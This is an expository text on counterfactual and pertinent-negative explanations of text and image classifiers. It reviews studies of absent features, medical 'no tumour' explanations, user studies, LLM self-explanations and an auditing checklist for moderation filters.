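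Planting a rule in the training texts gives more control. In one experiment in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), every text in one class contained the name "John", and the texts in the other class had a random word in its place. The researchers had also tried leaving the place empty, but then a model could predict the class from the length of the text.

The experiment examined how much explanations vary between training runs, but the same design could test removal methods. Once a network has learned the rule, removing "John" should change the class and removing any other word should not. A removal method that fails this test is adding a signal, and researchers could measure how often this happens for each kind of model.

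Such a test could determine which replacements a network processes properly, but not whether opposing words should stay. We know the word-count classifier's full rule, and it works properly when words are deleted, yet "wonderful" is still sufficient alone and insufficient beside "slow". A reader needs the first result to learn what is enough for the classifier to label a text positive, and the second to learn which words produced the label for this particular review.

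## Which absent words an explanation can identify

A program that adds words to a text has more candidates than one that removes them, because it can choose from the whole vocabulary rather than only the words in the text. It often finds several additions that change the class, so someone has to decide which of those absent words belong in the explanation.

### Several absences pass the same test

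Adding "boring", "awful" or the pair "dull" and "not" to "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot" changes its classification to negative. Since all three additions change the class, the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties. Choosing the fewest added words leaves "boring" and "awful" tied, while choosing the largest drop in the classifier's score favours "awful".

The number of candidates also depends on how far the text is from the boundary between the classes.

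| Review | Score | Single words that would make it negative |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful score | 0.8 | slow, not, dull, boring, awful |
| Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot | 1.8 | boring, awful |
| Great cast, wonderful score | 2.8 | awful |

The most lukewarm review has the longest list. With a full vocabulary, a review that scored just above zero could have hundreds of one-word pertinent negatives. "Awful" is on all three lists, so a program that always reported the strongest word would give these reviews the same explanation, which would be true but would reveal nothing specific to any one review.

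Dhurandhar and colleagues expected the list of pertinent negatives to be overwhelming when classes are very different, and they think pertinent positives are probably sufficient in those cases. For text, the list isn't short even when classes are similar. Favourable and unfavourable film reviews share a subject and most of their words, but there are many ways to complain about a film, and adding any of them might flip the class. Flu and pneumonia are easier to tell apart by absent symptoms because doctors look for a limited set of them.

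### A class defined by a missing name

Researchers can test what happens when the correct explanation is a word's absence by building data in which that absence determines the class. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert planted the name "John" in half of 10,000 ten-word sentences. In one version of the data, the other half contained "James" in its place. In the other version, a random word replaced "James", so the class depended only on whether "John" occurred.

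They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa 200 times on each data set, changing only the random seed. The seed controls the order of the training texts, which neurons are temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final layer. They then compared equally accurate models. For the version with two names, these were 100 models that classified every test sentence correctly. The version with one name could also be learned with perfect accuracy.

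The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation. To measure agreement, the researchers correlated each model's word scores for a sentence with the other models' average scores. A value of 1 would mean that all the models had the same pattern of scores, and random scores would give about 0.

For sentences with "John" or "James", agreement was nearly perfect and the name received almost all of the relevance. For sentences without either name, agreement fell to about 0.7. In one of these sentences, "today" replaced the name. The average relevance scores were flatter, and were usually highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around "today".

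The correct explanation for this class is that "John" is missing. A method that scores only the words present cannot express this, so it has to divide the credit among words that the rule ignores. Someone who didn't know the rule could still find an agreement of 0.7 reassuring, so agreement between models is weak evidence that the highlighted words matter.

A random word often doesn't fit where a name should be, and Loncour and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences became incoherent. A model could have used this misfit as a second clue, so part of the relevance around "today" may be legitimate.

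A search for pertinent negatives should do well here, since replacing "today" with "John" ought to change the class, but the researchers did not run one. Their task is also unusually favourable to such a search, because by construction only one absent word matters.

Agreement also differed between classes in real data, when models sorted French press articles into information and opinion. This is consistent with models recognising one of the classes by what it lacks, but information and opinion articles differ in many other ways that could produce the same result.

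### Words that a filter rules out

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined networks trained on reviews of films, electronic products and businesses. A filter in these networks scores a three-word phrase by adding up a score for the word in each position. The following scores come from one filter in the network for electronic products.

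| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |

The researchers had found that phrases from real reviews almost never score highly in all three places. In the network for electronic products, each filter's best real phrase scored on average 30% less than the best possible combination of words. One explanation they tested is that some places serve to exclude words. For example, "really" adds only 1.86 in the middle place, but "not" subtracts 3.40.

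To find these exclusions, they searched for low-scoring phrases that differed by one word from a high-scoring phrase. "Upset" lowers the total mainly because it replaces "pleased", the word that contributed most of the score. "Not" lowers it by cancelling much of the effect of "pleased", which stays in the phrase. The filter therefore responds strongly to "pleased" only if the word before it isn't "not".

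Low totals matter because weak responses hardly affect the classification. For film reviews, Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter and discarded every response below it. This removed about 44% of the responses, and accuracy rose slightly.

This kind of absence is specific to a position. "Not" can occur elsewhere in the review without weakening the filter's response to "'m really pleased", because the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. An explanation that identified "not" as the missing word but omitted its position would therefore be incomplete.

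Looking at positions doesn't reduce the number of candidates. In "is surprisingly good", replacing the middle word with "not", "only", "no" or "probably" lowers the total from 9.42 to between 1.70 and 3.44. The evidence also concerns only filters, and a lower response from one filter doesn't necessarily change the class. The study doesn't measure how many predictions depend on such exclusions.

### Encoded absences in image networks

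Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give a general definition. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A network can respond to a concept's absence if it has a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive activation, such as a different concept or a bias, that the negative weight can reduce. In the film-review classifier, "great" raises the score and "awful" has a negative weight, so the score is high when "great" is present and "awful" is absent.

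This definition is looser than that of a pertinent negative because it requires the activation to fall but not the class to change. All five words with negative weights satisfy it, including "dull", which cannot change the example review's class on its own, and "slow", which the review already contains.

Hesse and colleagues object to the way the 2018 method treats black pixels as absence. Treating black as absence makes sense for white digits on a black background, but black can mean something in a photograph. If an explanation highlights black pixels, it is unclear whether the network relies on something black or on something missing. The objection also applies to zero vectors and mask tokens, which a network may treat as information, but not to word counts, where a zero means only that the word does not occur.

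They also propose a way to find features whose absence matters, because attributions cannot mark what is missing. Suppose a network recognises an Irish setter partly because the picture shows no features of a spaniel. Their method, non-target attribution, computes the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds, where features that count against the class receive negative scores. They also search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation most.

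They tested the remedy on a tiny network that separated images with a green pixel from images without one. For the output "no green pixel", ordinary attributions marked only red and blue pixels, which occur in both classes. On an image that contained a green pixel, the attribution for the same output marked that pixel as negative. A method that swaps patches between images also found the green pixel, but could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both. Replacing "great" with "awful" in a review is ambiguous in the same way.

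The main experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each channel or neuron in the final layer before classification, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activated that channel or neuron least.

| Network | Activation with no patch | With a random patch | With a least-activating patch |
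|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 neurons of ViT-B/16. Encoded absences are evidently common in these networks. But if nearly every channel excludes something, a channel's exclusion of a concept is weak evidence that the exclusion mattered to a particular decision.

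Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's decisions. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. This changed the predicted class for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch can also contain evidence for another class. When they allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore still changed some predictions, but far fewer. They consider this estimate conservative because they chose patches for only one channel.

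When a classifier has more than two classes, an added word can change the prediction by lowering the score for the original class or by raising the score for another. Adding "goalkeeper" to a political headline might change its class to sport by raising the score for sport, even if the score for politics stays the same. The word would still be a pertinent negative, since the original class depends on its absence. The change of class alone doesn't show whether the word counted against politics or for sport.

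Hesse and colleagues also found that channels that respond to one class often seemed to exclude features of a similar class. For example, a channel that responds to Border collies seemed to exclude features of Leonbergers. This fits the 2018 expectation that absences matter most between close classes. However, the evidence is a few examples, and the researchers hand-picked three of the eight patches they found for each channel. The full sets also contained other concepts.

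Their last experiment shows how a correction that overlooks absences can fail. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The network learned to rely on the patch, and its accuracy on pictures without patches was 51%. Penalising the patch's influence on the "benign" score, a standard correction, raised this accuracy to 77%. But when malignant lesions had a patch, the corrected network recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

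Penalising the patch's influence on the "malignant" score as well raised the share of malignant lesions with a patch that the network recognised to 43%. Accuracy on pictures without patches reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias. That seems too strong, because the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, about twice the share it recognised with one.

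### A list of excluded words for a whole class

Hesse and colleagues worked only with images and left language models to future work, so applying their remedy to the film-review classifier is an untested illustration. To find what the positive class excludes, we would calculate how much each word in a collection of negative reviews raises or lowers the score. For this classifier, the effect is the word's weight multiplied by its count. The table uses invented word frequencies for 100 negative reviews, none of which repeats a word.

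| Word | Reviews containing it | Effect where it occurs | Average effect over 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 60 | −1.2 | −0.72 |
| boring | 20 | −2.5 | −0.50 |
| slow | 30 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| awful | 6 | −3.5 | −0.21 |
| dull | 10 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

This produces one list for the whole positive class without searching through combinations of words. The order still depends on whether we rank words by their effect where they occur, which puts "awful" first, or by their average effect, which puts "not" first. The averages would also change with a different collection of negative reviews.

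A neural network would add another difficulty, because a word's effect can change with its context. Suppose "boring" lowers the positive score by 1 in 60 reviews but raises it by 1 in 40 others, where it follows "not". The average effect is only −0.2, which makes an influential word look unimportant. Listing phrases would help, but it would make the list longer.

SHAP, an attribution method that Mothilal and colleagues examined, can score absent words for a single text if the input is a list of word counts. The SHAP tutorial *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* points out that the absence of a word such as "bad" is often as important as the words that are present. For a linear classifier, the standard SHAP score is the word's weight multiplied by the difference between its count in the text and its average count in a set of comparison texts.

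If one comparison review in ten contains "boring", its absence adds 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 to the score of a review without it. If one in a hundred contains "awful", its absence adds only 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. This ranking favours words a reader might have expected, much as doctors choose pertinent negatives from the symptoms they might have expected. But the absence of "boring" adds the same 0.25 to every review without it, so for this kind of classifier SHAP takes the absent words for every text from the same list.

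### Explaining a diagnosis of "no tumour"

Explanations of medical image classifications routinely have to account for absences, because many scans show no tumour. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) present an algorithm that uses the classifier and a data set to compute an explanation template in advance, then projects it onto each new scan. The algorithm needs no access to the classifier's internals. They built it into a tool called nito and tried it on several medical data sets.

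The underlying theory appears in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024), where a set of pixels explains "no tumour" if it meets two conditions. Keeping those pixels unchanged must make "no tumour" very likely whatever the rest of the scan looks like. Changing some of them, perhaps together with other pixels, must produce "tumour".

Tumours are rare, so if the probabilities come from the general population, nearly every scan gets the answer "no tumour", and a single harmless pixel can appear to guarantee that answer. Chockler and Halpern would therefore use scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and require both probabilities to be very close to 1. A filter for threatening messages has the same problem. If one message in a thousand is a threat, almost any ordinary word seems to guarantee that a message is harmless.

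Most explanation tools for images start by ranking the pixels. Chockler and Halpern see no obvious ranking for "no tumour", because a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain. They point out that a radiologist would pick the most suspicious regions and say why they are not tumours. An explanation of a text can also start with what looks suspicious. "I hate surprises" contains the suspicious word "hate" but does not name a group of people. The word "hate" makes the missing group name worth mentioning, unlike thousands of other missing words.

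They also propose a simpler explanation that uses medical knowledge. If doctors know the smallest possible size of a tumour, the explanation can be a net of pixels that are spaced more closely than that size and could not belong to a tumour, because any tumour would have to touch the net. For the film-review classifier, the net is two words, "great" and "wonderful". Only these words have positive weights, and the default class is negative, so every review that lacks both is negative. With a real vocabulary, the net would need to include every word of praise the classifier recognises.

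A set of absent words that characterizes a whole class does not explain every text in it. "Great cast, awful plot" contains "great", one of the two words, but is still negative.

In a later paper, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, the group adapts the explanation to each image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that masking is less useful for explaining negative diagnoses, because it is a way to locate a tumour and the classifier has detected none. They instead look for a small change to the image that would make the classifier detect one.

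The program computes and stores explanations for images that the classifier labels as diseased. For a scan labelled healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and retrieves the pixel values that explain that image's label. It then shifts a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values in steps, and enlarges the rectangle if the label does not change. The better of two versions succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 pictures of skin lesions, within set limits on how different the altered image could be. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

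The same idea could work for text. The classifier labels "A film about two brothers" negative by default. The most similar positive review might be "A wonderful film about two brothers", whose pertinent positive is "wonderful". Adding that word to the original gives a score of 0.8 and changes its class, so the retrieved review breaks the tie between "great" and "wonderful". The method fails to explain positive reviews for this classifier, because the program would retrieve the pertinent positive of a negative review, which is empty when negative is the default class.

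Kelly and colleagues note that their results depend on the variety of the stored images. For text, the program could suggest a missing word only if that word occurred in one of the stored explanations.

### One text or the whole class

Unlike a class-wide list, a flip found for one text has been checked on that text, because the classifier returned a different class when the text was changed. "Not" has the largest average effect in the table of excluded words, but adding it to the example review lowers the score only to 0.6, which leaves the review positive. Someone who used the list to explain this review would draw the wrong conclusion. However, when a program reports "awful" for one review and "boring" for a similar one, the difference may come only from how it breaks ties.

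If a classifier adds up weights, the two approaches can be combined exactly. The excluded words, ranked by their effect where they occur, are "awful", "boring", "dull", "not" and "slow". A word is a one-word pertinent negative of a positive review if its effect is at least as large as the review's score. For a review that scores 1.8, only "awful" and "boring" qualify. The ranked list and the score are therefore enough to identify every one-word pertinent negative without a search. In a neural network, the order may differ between texts, so the search is still necessary.

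A word can also flip the class without being relevant to the subject of the text. If the training reviews covered restaurants as well as films, "undercooked" might have a large negative weight. Adding it to a film review would then change the class, although no reader would have expected it there. Grouping words by topic, as CAT does for its edits, could help screen out such words.

A possible compromise is to keep only the words that flip this text and rank them by how often they occur in contrast-class texts on the same subject. With the invented frequencies above, "boring" would come before "awful", and "not" and "dull" would drop out because neither flips the review alone. None of these studies tests such a ranking on text. The ranking would put rare words last, including any that the classifier had learned to react to by accident, and someone checking the classifier for faults would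 want to see those first.

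## What the explanations tell people about a classifier

Suppose a program reports that a classifier labelled "Great cast, wonderful score, slow plot" positive partly because "boring" is absent. This result supports the conclusion that the classifier would have labelled the review negative if it had contained "boring". A reader may also conclude that the classifier relies on "boring" in general, or that the word really is a sign of an unfavourable review, but the result supports neither conclusion.

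Anyone can check that conclusion with one query, by adding the word and running the classifier, which returns −0.7. Checking whether the classifier relies on the word in general takes many queries on other texts. Neither check shows whether the word matters in the world. For example, the classifier used a stock phrase that Ross and colleagues had planted in its training data as a clue, but the phrase would mislead anyone else who relied on it.

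Even the checked claim holds only for the trained model it was checked on. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in whether a nearby change to the input flips their prediction and in how large that change must be. Changing only the final classifying layer altered this behavior while accuracy stayed much the same.

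### What people read into a correct flip

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank explains that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years and apply again.

Her plan depends on a balance above $14,000 also being enough, and on the advice still holding when she is 34. She may also assume that people in similar circumstances get similar advice. A correct counterfactual guarantees none of this, and she cannot tell whether it is true of the bank's model.

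The film review allows the same three assumptions, and two of them are false.

| What a reader might assume about "boring" | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More of it also makes the review negative | add "boring" twice | −3.2, negative |
| The flip survives other changes to the review | add "boring" and a second "wonderful" | 0.6, positive |
| Similar reviews flip too | add "boring" to "Great cast, wonderful score" | 0.3, positive |

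The assumption about quantity always holds for a classifier that adds up weights, but it can fail for a neural network, where the effect of a second "boring" depends on the words around it.

Günther and colleagues want whoever supplies an explanation to state its limits in plain language on an "explanation card". Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. Any larger sum also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the decision.

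The cards were developed for tables with a modest number of columns. For the word-count classifier, a card could still state an exact condition, such as "adding 'boring' makes this review negative as long as any other changes raise the score by no more than 0.7." For a neural network that reads words in order, writing such a sentence would require much more testing or proof.

### Two user studies of CAT

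Chemmengath and colleagues tested explanations on 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. Each question showed a news headline, an edited version of it, and the class the classifier gave the edited version. Participants had to say which class the classifier had given the original. They could choose business, science and technology, sports, world, or "can't tell".

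One headline was "HP Moves Deeper Into Consumer Electronics". With "Energy Consumption" at the end instead, the classifier would have chosen science and technology.

In one study, 37 people answered seven questions each for CAT, CAT without its topics, and GYC. In the other, 38 people answered five questions each for the same two versions of CAT and for MiCE with and without its training stage. Participants also rated each method from 1 to 5 for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

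Both versions of CAT led to significantly more correct answers than GYC. MiCE came much closer to CAT than GYC did, but CAT still did better. CAT also received the best ratings, with its highest score for understandability.

Seeing the original headline made the task easier, because participants could guess the class from it without using the explanation. No group saw headlines alone, so the studies could not measure how much any explanation helped. Participants could also rule out the class of the edited version, and one complained that the survey should have removed that class from the options.

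The ratings also have weaknesses. Participants did not see the methods' names, but the instructions identified in advance which explainer would supply extra information about topics. One participant asked what a "complete" or "sufficient" explanation could mean when only a word had changed, and whether the task was to guess the article's category or the classifier's prediction. Those are different tasks, and the survey should have made clear which one it meant.

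CAT's studies also did not ask anyone to predict the class of a new headline. They therefore did not test simulatability, a stricter standard mentioned in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), under which a good explanation lets people predict how a model will treat related inputs. The studies provide no evidence that readers learned anything about the classifier beyond the headline in front of them.

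Pertinent negatives have come closest to being tested separately in work on photographs of faces, where people rated them slightly more useful than other explanations. According to *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019), participants also found that seeing a contrastive explanation after Grad-CAM or LIME added more than seeing either of those after a contrastive explanation. These are only opinions, and a person can find an explanation useful but still misunderstand the classifier.

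### Absence is harder to learn from

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a rule is harder to learn when it depends on a feature's absence rather than its presence, which they call the feature-positive effect. Tufts University's *Concepts*, a teaching page, describes a classroom demonstration in which students repeatedly choose between two number patterns and find out immediately whether they were right. The vast majority learn the rule within ten trials when the correct pattern is the one with a particular element. If the correct pattern is instead the one without it, students almost certainly will not learn the rule in 20 trials, even with the same pairs of patterns.

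In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) found the same asymmetry in adults who had to tell cards of letters apart. The clue was a pair of matching letters on one side of the card. People who had to respond to the match solved the task in significantly fewer trials than those who had to respond to its absence.

Moderators who watch a filter's decisions all day would therefore probably notice a word whose presence triggers flags long before one whose absence does. That is a good argument for programs that name missing words, since people are unlikely to find them unaided. But the experiments concern people who discover a rule by trial and error, while the usefulness of pertinent negatives depends on how well people reason with an absence that somebody has pointed out to them.

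### The same search can produce a trick

People can use the same search to explain a classifier or to deceive it, because both involve finding a small change that flips the class. El Zini and Awad give the example of a hate speech filter, where an edit that explains why the filter flagged a post also shows the post's author how to get it through.

Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that their work resembles attack methods and present it as an adaptation of them. They note that attacks generally add and remove features at the same time, while their method only adds features in one search and only removes them in the other. The search for a pertinent positive also has a different goal, which is to preserve the class.

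The reply works for pertinent positives, because an attacker has little use for a shorter text that gets the same verdict. It is much weaker for pertinent negatives, because many attacks only add words. Adding "overall" and "today" to the review flips the verdict of the classifier that averages word embeddings, and a spammer can pad an email with harmless words.

El Zini and Awad distinguish adversarial texts from counterfactuals by meaning. An adversarial text usually reads the same to a person as the original, whereas a counterfactual changes something that a person could act on. By that standard, an edit involving "awful" is a counterfactual, while one involving "today" is adversarial.

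This distinction is better, but a program cannot make it by examining the classifier alone. A person has to judge whether the correct label changed along with the predicted one. The 2018 autoencoder does not help, because a trick can also look realistic. A trick still shows something true about the classifier, often what a person checking for faults most wants to see.

Explanations can also mislead. Chemmengath and colleagues warn that a developer could attach mislabelled topics to CAT's edits, or leave out sensitive topics so that nobody finds a bias.

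### Small changes of wording

People might expect an explanation to stay roughly the same when they reword a review without changing its meaning. El Zini and Awad examined whether this holds for MiCE and Polyjuice, using 977 restaurant reviews. They measured how close texts were by comparing their embeddings from language models such as GPT-2.

The proximity test checks whether a counterfactual resembles real reviews of the contrast class. When the test used only a few neighbouring reviews, it marked a great many counterfactuals as outliers, especially Polyjuice's. When it used more, it marked almost none of Polyjuice's as outliers, but still marked some of MiCE's.

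Connectedness measures whether a chain of similar texts leads from the original to the counterfactual. Under the strictest setting, only about half of each program's counterfactuals were connected. This result is hard to interpret because the written definition requires every text in the chain to have the same class, but an original and its counterfactual have different classes by design.

A program is stable if it gives similar reviews similar counterfactuals. Polyjuice and MiCE generally did, though both showed considerable scatter, Polyjuice less than MiCE. Among the most similar reviews, Polyjuice was more stable when the edit made the review positive, and MiCE was more stable when the edit made it negative.

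El Zini and Awad then reworded the reviews slightly and generated the counterfactuals again. In a sample of 300, Polyjuice's new texts stayed closer to its old ones than MiCE's did. Polyjuice averaged 0.38 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, and MiCE averaged 0.32. MiCE's texts also became less like real reviews.

They conclude that Polyjuice is more robust, and credit its use of internal numerical representations. They also remark that the result makes sense because their distances come from the same kind of representation, so the measure favours Polyjuice. More fundamentally, Polyjuice generates text without using the classifier, so we can't learn anything about the classifier's reasons from its robustness.

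An explanation should sometimes change when a review is reworded. If the rewording raises the review's score from 1.8 to 2.8, "boring" stops being a pertinent negative, and an explanation that still listed it as one would be wrong.

### Five methods on the same texts

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods on a BERT classifier. The test data were 1,000 film-review sentences and 1,000 question-sentence pairs, for which the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

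HotFlip began as an adversarial attack. It uses the gradient of the classifier's output to choose the word replacements that should change that output most. CLOSS searches in a similar way, but first uses BERT to generate plausible replacements. Polyjuice and the two versions of FIZLE do not use gradients. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo to write the edit, and its guided version first prompts it for the important words.

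In the table, a similarity of 1 would mean the text was unchanged. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2 predicts the edited text, so lower values mean more ordinary language.

| Method | Flip rate: reviews | Flip rate: questions | Similarity: reviews | Similarity: questions | Perplexity: reviews | Perplexity: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
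| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

CLOSS changed nearly every verdict. The methods in which a language model writes the whole edit produced more natural text, but they flipped fewer than half of the verdicts on the questions. McAleese and Keane describe this as a trade-off between changing the class and writing plausible text, and recommend combining the two approaches.

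The trade-off is not strict. HotFlip could choose any word in the vocabulary but still flipped fewer texts than CLOSS, which could choose only plausible ones. Polyjuice's fluency on the reviews comes partly from rewriting so much of them. GPT-4-Turbo's flip rate fell on both tasks when it was first asked for the important words.

An edit written by a language model can mislead people if nobody runs the classifier on it. Running the classifier on every edit and discarding the ones that fail prevents this, but FIZLE would then leave 58% of the question pairs without an explanation.

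### When the classifier explains itself

A large language model can classify a text and then describe what would have changed its answer. Researchers test such a description by making the change and submitting the edited text to the model again.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues did this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six data sets. On single-sentence film reviews, the edited text received the intended label between 42% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the successful edits differed from the original by an average of 42% to 80% of the length of the longer text, which is closer to writing a new review than to identifying a word.

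The outcome also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. One reasoning model's success rate on the film sentences was 92% in a fresh conversation and 54% with the earlier exchange included. On school mathematics problems, where the task was to change the problem to produce a given answer, Mistral Small's rate rose from 0% in a fresh conversation to 86% with the earlier exchange included. Presumably the model repeated the answer it had just seen, so leaving the old conversation in a test can make a model that fails completely appear to succeed.

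It is hard to tell whether an edit to a text is the smallest possible, because nobody can try every sentence. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using small invented tables, with each case described in words. For instance, a model might read a person's age and education and predict whether they earn more than $50,000. Each table contained every combination of its two to four features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases in all. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case, so they could look up the smallest change that would flip it.

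The seven models tested included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, their answers nearly always changed the prediction, but with much larger edits than necessary. For example, o3 succeeded every time on all three tables, but to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. The equivalent for a film review would be adding far more negative words than it takes to turn a positive verdict negative.

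When models were told to make the smallest change, their edits were often too small to change the prediction. On the income table, the average share of edits that changed it fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any table, and the average was about 15%.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. For Llama 3.3 on the income table, 91.4% of them still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable predictions were not the cause, at least in that setting. o3 always picked the nearest of four cases correctly, which suggests that arithmetic was not the obstacle for the strongest models either.

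In a sample of 30 reasoning traces, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer and often referred to the classifier as another system that it could not examine. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

The newest of these tests uses ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave ten Llama and Qwen models film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other. They also measured the share of each model's edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. The figures in the table are averages over three ways of prompting.

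| Task and model family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model | Edits on marked evidence, smallest | Edits on marked evidence, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% | 89% | 33% | 50% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% | 87% | 30% | 59% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama | 20% | 89% | 26% | 51% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen | 51% | 94% | 34% | 50% |

The smallest models had 1 or 1.5 billion parameters and the largest had 70 or 72 billion. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

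One prompting method had the model list the words behind its verdict and then change only those. This put the most edits on the marked evidence in 15 of 20 comparisons. Kalyvas and colleagues say that it also made the explanations less faithful, so they looked better than they were. Their figures only partly support this. The list lowered the flip rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, but averaged over the 20 comparisons, the flip rate was 63% with the list, 62% with a plain request, and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer.

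The warning about appearances is still sound. As in the invoice study, agreement with people shows that the reasons are sensible, but not that the model used them.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, while Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong link between success and model size. Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. A model can flip a film review by replacing criticism with praise, even if it cannot locate its own decision boundary. In an example from the Kalyvas paper, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The label changes, but because all three complaints were removed at once, a reader cannot tell which of them mattered.

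All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Either way, a program can run the model on each candidate edit, as CELL does, and keep only the edits that work.

### Reading an explanation in an audit

Suppose a moderation filter flags the post "My Muslim neighbours hate the new parking rules", and an explanation program reports that the post would have passed without the word "Muslim". An auditor could proceed as follows.

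1. Run the edited post through the version of the filter now in use. If the filter is a language model, start a fresh conversation. An explanation that fails here is simply false.
2. If the program replaced a word, run the deletion and the insertion separately to see which of them changes the verdict.
3. Ask people to label both versions without showing them the filter's verdicts. Both versions of this post are harmless, so the flip exposes a fault. If people's labels had changed along with the filter's, the word might have been a fair reason.
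4. Before saying that the filter is biased against Muslims, put the word into a large sample of other harmless posts and count the flags. The hate speech study made such a count, which is evidence of a general problem in a way that one flipped post is not.
5. Treat a missing word as one of several possible answers. Ask how many other single words would also have changed the verdict, and how the program chose among them.
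6. Look at abusive posts that the filter let through as well as harmless ones that it flagged. Add ordinary words such as "today" to posts that it rightly flags, and see whether any of them slip past.

The auditor should have the exact words that change the filter's decision. It is harder to decide whether people whose posts are flagged should have them too. Someone whose harmless post was removed has a good claim to know why, but an abusive user could learn from the same explanation what to change. The filter's operator could name the kind of content that led to the flag and save the exact edit for the appeal, where a person reads the post.
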